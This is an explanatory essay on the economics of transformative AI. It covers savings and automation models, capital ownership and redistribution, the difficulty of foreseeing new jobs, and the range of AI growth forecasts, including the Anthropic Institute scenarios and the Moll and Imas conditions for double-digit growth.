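*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes an economy that shrinks for the opposite reason. In its model, people work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. Programmers write code, which combines with machines to produce goods, while other workers provide services that machines can't. At first, no code survives from one generation to the next, but then 70 percent of it does.

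At first, programmers are in demand and wages rise. But old code does the same work as new code, so companies soon need fewer programmers, who move into services and push down wages there. Young people with lower wages save less, and part of what they do save goes into buying the rights to old code. Less money is left for machines:

| Change from the starting point | Young people save 20% | Young people save 85% |
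|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Stock of machines in the long run | −65% | −36% |
| Wages in the long run | −25% | −2% |

In the left-hand column, later generations are 16.5 percent worse off than if the better technology had never arrived. Savings finance investment, as the standard reply requires, but they are too small to pay for enough machines. The shortage of machines more than doubles the interest rate, which mainly benefits old people, who spend the money. If families planned for all their future descendants, the high interest rate would lead them to save more, which would end the shortage.

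A period in this model lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves governments plenty of time to act. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that in some cases a small improvement in robots makes later generations poorer, while a large one makes them richer. Transfers between generations can ensure that every generation gains.

How much AI owners save also determines when automation no longer needs workers' savings, a point Edhan and Hellman call "breakaway". Suppose capital and AI earn 50 percent of national income, their owners save 30 percent of that, and maintaining and extending automation costs 18 percent of national income. The owners' savings equal 15 percent of national income, so workers have to finance the other 3 percent. If automation cuts wages too fast at this stage, workers save less and automation loses part of its funding. Once capital and AI earn more than 60 percent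 of national income, the owners' savings can cover the full cost.

Another round of automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers output, because it moves income to people whose savings fund more automation. Edhan and Hellman assume fixed saving rates, so owners in their model always save and invest the same share of their income. If they are right, a shortage of savings is mainly a danger during the transition. After breakaway, the economy would need neither workers' labour nor their savings, so workers who reached that point without owning capital would have little to offer.

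### Who owns the machines?

In a fully automated economy, people's incomes depend almost entirely on what they own, and ownership is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

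One way to spread the gains is a universal basic income, which gives everyone the same regular payment. Its effect on inequality depends mostly on which taxes fund it. The payment also has to grow with the economy. A payment of 12,000 dollars a year is 15 percent of an average income of 80,000 dollars, but if average income grew 20 percent a year for ten years, the same payment would be only 2.4 percent of it.

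Universal basic capital gives people a share of the capital, so their income grows with it. Suppose capital earns 90 percent of national income and everyone has an equal stake in a fund that owns a fifth of it. Each person then receives 18 percent of the average income. If the economy is ten times its present size, with the same population, each person receives 1.8 times today's average income without working. Growiec and colleagues think people shouldn't be able to sell their stakes, because many would lose them through fraud, bad luck or bad decisions, and Imas agrees. Imas points to Alaska's Permanent Fund as a working example of shared ownership, and says shared ownership would help with both dangers, since people could spend the dividends while the fund kept investing.

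The best tax for reducing inequality depends on how far automation has gone. A tax on the tokens that AI companies sell could work while those companies earn large profits. But software is easy to copy, so Growiec and colleagues expect most income to eventually go to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. A token tax would then raise little, and only a tax on capital would still work.

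Capital moves abroad much more easily than workers do, so a country that taxed it heavily might lose it if other countries did not do the same. One proposal is to base companies' contributions to a national fund on their sales in the country, wherever they keep their data centres. Countries that own little AI capital have a harder problem, because much of the income from automating their workers' jobs would go to foreign shareholders.

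## Why are new activities hard to foresee?

People who lose work to machines have often found other work in jobs that didn't exist before. The US Census Bureau's index of job titles first listed conference planners in 1990, artificial intelligence specialists in 2000 and wind turbine technicians in 2010. Optimists expect AI to create more new jobs like these. Sceptics ask which ones, and nobody can say with much confidence. That is weak evidence against the optimists, because nobody in 1940 could have said which new jobs were coming either.

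### More combinations than anyone can search

Most inventions combine things that already exist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* recounts how Edison came to the idea of lighting homes with electricity by combining the light bulb with the gas companies' distribution networks. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of growth on this process. Each successful combination becomes an ingredient for others, as the light bulb did for desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

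*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of invention, gives a numerical example. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. Suppose 1 percent of the pairs work. Inventors who test them all gain 49 ideas and start the next round with 149:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
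| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million |

If each test costs a million dollars, testing every pair in round 5 costs 1.6 trillion dollars. Round 6 would cost 153 trillion, about seven times American GDP in 2020. From then on, inventors can try only some of the pairs, and the inventions we get depend on which pairs they choose. Weitzman concludes that our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, since we will never run out of possible ideas.

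The number of possible combinations becomes enormous when more than two ideas can be combined. With 266 ideas, there are about 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer testing a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>.

A superintelligence would have some idea of which combinations to try. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, study how AI could help researchers find the promising ones, though they doubt that any AI could keep up for ever as the number of ideas grows. AI may also change which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. In the paper's own model, automating research can at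 first lead firms to combine more distant ideas. Beyond some point, firms may turn back to small improvements, because rivals would overtake a radical invention before it had paid for itself.

Better search helps inventors much more than it helps forecasters, because describing a future invention in useful detail requires doing a good part of the inventing.

### Uses that appear only at low prices

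In 1800, an ordinary worker would have had to work about 270 hours to buy as much candlelight as a modern 5,000-lumen street lamp gives in a ten-hour night. By 1992, the same amount of light took less than 25 seconds of work. Nobody in 1800 was paying to light empty roads until dawn, so a study of the candle trade could not have measured the demand for it.

The uses of cheap cognitive work are similarly hard to foresee. Suppose a lawyer charges 300 dollars to read a lease and one tenant in a hundred pays for it. At 3 dollars, most tenants might. At 3 cents, a household might have every contract it has ever signed reread whenever the law changes. We can learn almost nothing about that last use from sales at 300 dollars. For the same reason, the demand elasticities for AI that Demirer and colleagues measured, just above one, are a poor guide to demand at prices far below today's.

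### Inventions that have to wait

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but "solar photovoltaic electrician" entered the census index only in 2018. In between, panels had to become far cheaper, power companies had to accept electricity from rooftops, and governments had to decide whether to subsidise it. To predict the occupation, a forecaster in 1954 would have had to foresee all of this. If a new activity needs four such developments, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of happening within twenty years, the chance that all four do is about 6 percent.

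The best use of a technique may also be in an unrelated field. The first images from the Hubble Space Telescope were blurred because its main mirror had a flaw. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. An expert on medical screening would have had no particular reason to follow work on telescope images.

### Jobs that statistics record late

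In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". In 1910, they both gave it as "Inventor, aeroplane". The census index of occupations first listed airplane designers in its 1950 edition, 47 years after the brothers' first flight.

The delay comes from how the Census Bureau compiles the index. People describe their jobs in their own words, and coders match each description to a title in the index. Coders report descriptions that recur but fit no title, and managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. This is why sommeliers got their own entry only in 2010, although the job had existed for generations.

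The index captures jobs better once they have become common. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023) checked how often job titles appear in English-language books and found that the typical new title enters the index shortly before its use peaks, or in the same decade. A forecast would be most useful earlier, when only a few people do the job and the statistics don't show it. As of March 2026, the newest edition of the index was from 2018, so it listed no jobs that ChatGPT or its successors created.

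### New job titles since 1940

Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index, each with about 35,000 occupational titles, to find the titles added each decade. They discarded titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. They estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

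The 60 percent figure is imputed because the Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them. For *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), they got access to what people had written on their survey forms. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles added since 1970, compared with about one in three under the old method.

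If the old method exaggerated by as much for the whole period since 1940, the 60 percent would shrink to about a third. The true figure is probably in between, since the method should work better for older titles, which have had time to attract workers. Many of the new titles are also specialties within old activities. For example, "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, but people cared for their nails long before then.

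Autor and colleagues compared the wording of American patents with descriptions of jobs to find out where new work comes from. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers did. For example, they linked a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry workers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, and so linked a method for strengthening fingernails to people who sell nail care.

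New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents didn't predict them, although the two types of patent tended to affect the same occupations. New titles also arrived more slowly where competition from Chinese imports reduced demand for an occupation, and faster where changes in the age of the population raised it.

Government spending can have the same effect. During the Second World War, the American government financed large factories in some counties. In 1940 these counties and similar ones had shown no gap in the share of workers in new job titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. The national average was 7.2 percent. Nearly all the extra workers were in titles linked to technology. So a forecaster who knows where the money is going has some idea where new kinds of jobs will appear, even without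 knowing what they will be.

### What past forecasters got right

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. That requires annual growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year. The forecast did well even though Keynes had assumed there would be no important wars, and one began within a decade.

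Keynes also thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy most people's need to work. Full-time workers in rich countries still average 35 to 42 hours a week, according to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024). Someone whose hourly output rose sevenfold could cut a 40-hour week to fifteen and still earn 2.6 times as much as before. Most people preferred to earn more, probably in part because there were so many new things to buy.

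Keynes's forecast looks better over a whole lifetime. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and work at home rose 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, rather more than he would have expected. Most of the gain came from longer lives and longer retirements.

Keynes predicted total income much better than he predicted how people would use it. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) offers a reason why totals may be steadier than their parts. Suppose the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve. When the best known method is only average, one new combination in two is an improvement. When it is one standard deviation above average, one in six is an improvement, and at five standard deviations, fewer than one in three million are. Improvements quickly become rarer, but the number of possible combinations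 also grows very fast. The two effects can cancel out and leave steady growth, even though nobody knows which combination will succeed next.

Extrapolating the trend in a total can still mislead. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

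Official projections of employment by occupation can cover only the occupations on the forecasters' list. Someone who in 1970 had perfectly predicted employment in every title then in the index would still have had no entry for the specialties of 18.3 percent of later workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reduces the problem by projecting broader groups. Census staff filed AI specialists under "Computer scientists and systems analysts", so a forecaster in 1990 could have correctly predicted that this group would grow without knowing what its members would do. Old projections are also hard to check because statisticians keep redrawing the groups.

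### How models treat new tasks

The task models behind many AI growth forecasts include no new tasks. Jones and Tonetti explain that this follows from weak links. When every task is essential, a new task is one more that can hold production back. Suppose ten workers do two tasks, and each unit of output needs one unit of each. Five workers on each task produce five units. Adding a third essential task cuts output to about 3.3 units, because the same ten workers must now cover three tasks.

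Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and let people invent new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks. It was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions, so they left it for later research.

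Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put new tasks at the centre of their model. Tasks run from the oldest, *N* − 1, to the newest, *N*. Machines can do every task up to *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, with every task equally important and an elasticity of substitution of one, labour's share of income is

$$s_L = N - I$$

Automation raises *I* and lowers the labour share, while new tasks raise *N* and restore it. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and earn 60 percent of income. If machines take over ten of the 60, the labour share falls to 50 percent. If inventors then replace the ten oldest tasks with ten new ones that only people can do, the share returns to 60 percent.

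Automation can correct itself in this model because, when it lowers the cost of labor, companies have more reason to invent tasks that use workers. But if machines are cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, they end up doing all the work.

Unlike models of pure automation, this theory explains why the labour share rose in some decades and fell in others. The American labour share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. *New Frontiers* finds that automation reduced the demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before, while the effect of augmentation didn't grow to match. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures of innovation are too rough to settle the matter.

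### Who would do the new work?

Even if AI creates many new activities, people will get the work only where they keep some advantage over AI. In the past, people nearly always had an advantage over machines when an activity was new. A machine had to be designed for its task, which took years, while a person could learn a new job in months. AGI could learn a new job too, and once one copy had learned it, every copy would know it.

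Workers whose job titles entered the index between 2000 and 2018 earn about 5 percent more than similar workers in old titles, and about 10 percent more if the title is linked to technology. For titles from the 1970s, the premium has disappeared. Autor and colleagues think people in new jobs earn more because few others have the skills, and that the premium fades as the skills spread. If AI could learn those skills within days, there might be no period of scarcity for workers to profit from. The cost of the compute that could replace them would limit their wages from the start, as in Restrepo's later model.

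The share of the workforce in new activities depends on how long people keep those activities before machines take them over. Suppose new activities employing 1 percent of the workforce appear every year. If machines take over each activity after 40 years, 40 percent of the workforce is in such activities at any time. If machines take over after two years, the share is only 2 percent. To get back to 40 percent, new activities would have to employ 20 percent of the workforce every year, and the people in them would have to change jobs every two years.

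Many displaced workers would struggle to move that often. New work goes disproportionately to the young and the well educated, even within the same occupation. Only 7.2 percent of Americans in established jobs in 1940 were in new work ten years later, compared with 19 percent of those already in new work that year.

The hopeful argument is strongest for activities where buyers want a person, where the law requires one, or where robots remain clumsy. Some of these activities will surely be new, but we can't predict how many from the historical record of new job titles, because during that period no machine could learn a new job as readily as a person.

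### What a new good is worth

New activities also make it hard to measure how much richer people have become, because a new good has no earlier price. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed filling in the missing price with the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, now called the reservation price. People bought none of the good before it existed, just as they would have bought none at that price.

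Imagine a new kind of AI tutoring that costs 10 dollars an hour. A household buys 80 hours a year at that price. It would buy fewer hours if the price were higher, and none at 50 dollars. If demand falls in a straight line, the gain to the household is the triangle between the demand curve and the price:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(50-10)\times 80 = 1{,}600 \text{ dollars}$$

That is twice the 800 dollars it spends. Statisticians usually add a new good to a price index starting from its first recorded price, here 10 dollars, so the index misses the gain completely.

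The difficulty is that nobody has seen anyone buy the good at 49 dollars, so the reservation price depends on how economists extend the demand curve. With some curves, demand never quite reaches zero at any price. The gain can still be finite. If the elasticity of substitution between all goods is ε, and the new good takes a share *s* of spending, the cost of reaching a given standard of living is multiplied by

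$$(1-s)^{\frac{1}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

| Share of spending on the new good | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% cheaper | 1.0% cheaper | 0.25% cheaper |
| 10% | 19% cheaper | 10% cheaper | 2.6% cheaper |

A high elasticity (ε) means that the new good closely resembles things people could already buy, so it adds little. If ε is one or lower, the formula implies that people were infinitely badly off before the good existed, which is absurd. The method is therefore least useful for goods with no close substitute, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, even though those are the goods we would most like to value.

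### What we can predict without knowing the activities

Some limits apply to every new activity. People are awake for about sixteen hours a day, so an entertainment that takes up three of them leaves thirteen for everything else. Personal attention is even scarcer. If half the population worked 1,500 hours a year in one-to-one services, each person could receive about two hours of attention a day on average. Better technology couldn't raise that average unless people worked more or the services stopped being one-to-one.

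Budgets also limit the share of spending that new activities can take, because all shares must add up to 100 percent. In an economy ten times its present size, new activities could take 60 percent of spending and still leave four times today's spending for existing goods. If they took 95 percent, spending on existing goods would be half what it is now. This would avoid hardship only if those goods had become much cheaper or people wanted less of them.

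New activities also have to share scarce inputs with old ones. If the energy supply grows 5 percent a year and output grows 20 percent, the energy used per dollar of output has to fall by 12.5 percent a year. An activity that needs little energy can grow faster than average, but one that needs a lot has to outbid other users. We can therefore predict that energy will become more expensive if new activities need more of it than builders can supply, even if we don't know what those activities will be.

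## How soon could this happen, and why do forecasts differ?

Predictions of AI's effect on growth range from adding about a tenth of a percentage point a year to doubling the economy every year. Forecasters disagree about the technology, how fast companies will use it, and how fast the economy would grow without it.

### The range of forecasts

One of the lowest estimates is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work Americans do, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each task, and labour is a little over half of all costs, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade and GDP by about 1 percent. The 23 percent came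 from a study of computer vision and the 27 percent from early experiments with AI assistants. Both figures reflect AI as it was around 2023, when it could help with short tasks such as drafting a letter but could not work alone for a full day.

Moneywise describes similarly cautious scenarios from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In one that the bank considers reasonable, AI raises annual growth per person from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, which makes the average American about $2,900 a year richer by 2050.

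Other economists expect more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts published in 2023: 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year from Goldman Sachs, and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The highest numbers come mostly from people in the AI industry. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

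The table shows what each rate would do if it lasted ten years, taking 2 percent as normal growth:

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 1.22 times |
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1.23 times |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 1.4 times |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 4.8% | 1.6 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6 to 4 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 times |
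| Douglas | 100% | 1,024 times |

These forecasts make different kinds of claims. Acemoglu gave a best estimate, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner said what AI could do. Someone who gives 30 percent growth a one-in-ten chance could agree with Aschenbrenner's statement and still think ordinary growth is more likely.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Forecasts from different models are hard to compare, so Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a single model, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, that can produce both low and high numbers depending on the assumptions about AI. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The institute's parent company sells the Claude models and so has an interest in how important people think AI is, but the paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

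In the model, 62 percent of Americans work in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and AI affects only their tasks. Productivity rises by approximately

$$s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

where *s<sub>L</sub>* is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of workers' tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how often people actually use it for those tasks, and *a* is the gain each time, in logarithms. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. GDP rises by more than that because companies also invest more. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, and unemployment rises because few software engineers can become electricians overnight.

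| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
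| Labour share (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, but wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because AI can't do that work. Protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

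These results depend on how readily investors supply more capital. If capital responds a third as strongly as the model assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher.

Some of the model's omissions make growth too slow. It has no robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. New ideas in the model make people more productive but don't improve AI, so AI can't speed up its own development. Korinek and colleagues also call their estimate of AI's effect on research a likely lower bound. Other omissions make growth too fast. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from supply alone, so job losses never reduce spending at other businesses. Brown's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape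 the economy* (2026) adds that the model leaves out recessions and political resistance, such as opposition to data centres.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They then put the answers into the model to estimate GDP, which the survey didn't ask about. The typical respondent expects AI to match professionals at six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. The median estimate is GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

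Respondents disagree strongly, which the median doesn't show. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time. Thirty-nine percent say AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent say it never will. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the GDP calculation, and they may have thought about AI more than most.

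### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

One suggestion is to ask how much richer we will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich by then takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must then average about 25 percent a year for us to be ten times as rich by year 15.

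This exercise helps identify people who name a growth rate without working out what it implies. But we judge what counts as a lot of growth by our experience of slow growth. Income per person in China grew about 8 percent a year, a rate that more than triples income in 15 years. Many people would have found that far-fetched beforehand.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that in practice it would require all of these conditions:

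- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The best argument for fast adoption is that people can use AI on computers and phones they already own, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around electricity. New companies designed around AI can also take customers from slow adopters. These arguments are persuasive for office work, but 38 percent of Americans work in other occupations, and automating those jobs requires building robots first.

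On spending, Moll and Imas point to messy jobs, services where buyers want a person, and goods that need scarce materials. One reply comes from Restrepo's model, in which a bottleneck becomes more expensive until automating it is profitable. But that result is about the long run, while Moll and Imas's claim is about 10 to 15 years. Another reply, raised on Patel's podcast, is that people who sell services to one another spend some of their income on machine-made goods, but machines never buy those services, so money steadily flows out of the human part of the economy.

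Weak demand is less of a worry if machines are as profitable as explosive growth requires, because their owners would then put their savings into more machines.

Cyber incidents would have to be frequent as well as large to hold growth down. If output is growing 15 percent a year, an attack that permanently lowers output by 5 percent sets the economy back by less than five months. AI can also find and repair security flaws. The greater danger is probably that a few serious attacks would make companies and governments afraid to use AI, which would slow automation.

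Growth could surge without explosive progress in technology. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent although AI has added only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Nearly all the growth comes from automation and investment. That growth would slow again as AI ran out of cognitive tasks to take over, so the condition about research matters more for growth that lasts decades than for a burst of a few years.

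The five conditions aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up adoption and help build robots. That would make the chance of all five holding higher than the product of their individual probabilities. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, that product would be only 8 percent.

Moll has also bet on the outcome. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year. Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Under the contract, only humans count as population, even if statisticians start including AI systems.

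MacAskill's side staked 60,000 dollars against 240,000, so the bet breaks even at a 20 percent chance of fast growth. MacAskill could therefore think fast growth unlikely and still consider this a good bet. He would narrowly win under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. An older bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, sets a higher growth threshold but allows more time. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043.

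### Agents that can work together

AI agents have improved very quickly, but the wider economy looks much the same. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, explain this with two thresholds, one for competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics) and one for coordination (how well agents work together). Most tests measure a single agent, but companies compete as organisations. Imas argues that the most visible changes may come only when coordination improves.

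If a project passes through 20 agents and something important gets lost in 5 percent of handovers, only about a third of projects will be completed without such a loss. Making each agent better at its own task doesn't help. If only one handover in a thousand fails, 98 percent of projects succeed.

Better coordination could also change the size of companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because bargaining over every small job in a market is expensive. Managing people is also expensive, increasingly so as a firm grows, so beyond some size it is cheaper to buy from outside. If AI agents could coordinate in huge numbers at little cost, this limit on size might disappear, and a few enormous firms could do what thousands do now. Imas and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for AI that is far beyond people in both competence and coordination.

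Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. So far, Edlich and Slok's results fit this order, while Brynjolfsson's payroll data fit the opposite one, with employment affected before wages.

Another, simpler explanation is that people don't yet use AI for much of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks but people used it only about a tenth of the time, so it was involved in 1.4 percent of work. With a gain of 0.35 on each task, their formula gives a total productivity increase of 0.3 percent. That is too small to detect in national statistics, however well or badly the agents coordinated.

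### The latest figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis now estimates that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which is ordinary growth. An early estimate, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu, was 1.5 percent, below the 2.1 percent markets had expected. Growth picked up in the third quarter, but spending on data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) argues that productivity figures won't show the boom until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it.

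Workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter, Brown reports. This is the direction all three Anthropic Institute scenarios predict. But the share has been falling since the early 2000s, so AI can't be the whole cause. (The scenarios start from 60 percent, a conventional round figure, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, discussed superintelligence in his opening remarks to a conference on productivity and jobs. The Bank for International Settlements published the remarks on 26 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026), he said productivity growth had been reasonably strong in recent quarters but had not made a lasting shift upwards.

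Warsh described three illustrative scenarios. In the first, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is also faster, but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints after heavy investment, share prices fall, and unemployment rises more than in the second. The economy then recovers, but without the productivity gains investors had expected. He also said superintelligence could differ from electricity and the combustion engine because it might produce ideas itself, in which case growth could stay well above average.

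### How earlier forecasts did

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

This is a good reason to take AI companies seriously when they predict what their models will do, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions about GDP, which also depends on hospitals, builders and governments. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. The forecasts Todd scored can't show whether Moll and Imas are right, because a company can correctly predict its revenue and its next model and still misjudge how quickly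 a hospital will change.

### Where the forecasters part ways

The Anthropic Institute's formula helps show how much each assumption matters. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks AI can affect rises 2.5-fold, how often people use it rises threefold, and the gain per use rises about 2.7-fold. Together these make the productivity gain 20 times larger, and each accounts for roughly a third of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Someone slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu about all three could therefore reach a very different forecast.

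Two of the three factors describe what AI can do. Todd's results suggest revising both upwards, and Moll and Imas would be unlikely to object, since they call themselves extremely bullish on AI. They disagree with the industry mostly about what happens after AI gains these capabilities.

Timing also depends on adoption. Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI that does amazing things won't affect the economy if nobody uses it. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. Past technologies usually took decades to spread. Even the extreme scenario assumes slower adoption than the recent spread of AI assistants, but trying an assistant is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

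How easily tasks substitute for one another matters less for forecasts of 2030 than for later ones. While AI does only a small part of the work, the saving on each task adds about the same amount to productivity however easily tasks substitute, so the formula for near-term gains leaves out the elasticity of substitution. Once AI does most cognitive work, the tasks that hold output back can determine whether it rises by a fifth or more than doubles. Economists who agree about 2030 could therefore make very different forecasts for 2045.

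Long-run forecasts also differ because AI may speed up research much more in some fields than in others. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI takes over the non-physical work of science, and output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. A forecaster thinking of software will expect much faster progress than one thinking of medicine.

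People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about explosive growth because they started with different beliefs. Suppose AI completes a month-long research project, and two people both consider this five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. One started with a 2 percent chance of explosive growth, based on 150 years of steady American growth, and now puts it at 9 percent. The other started at 30 percent, based on how growth accelerated over thousands of years, and now puts it at 68 percent. Both reasoned correctly, but the gap between them grew from 28 to 59 percentage points. Bond prices won't resolve the disagreement, because they would be much the same whether investors gave explosive growth no chance or a small one.

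Growth figures could bring the forecasts closer together, but probably not soon, since almost all the difference between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios appears after 2027. In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent by 2030, compared with a peak of 4.7 percent in the dot-com boom. Growth that high would be hard to explain without AI. We would learn much less from growth of 2.4 percent, because it would fit the modest scenario and an ordinary good year without AI about equally well.
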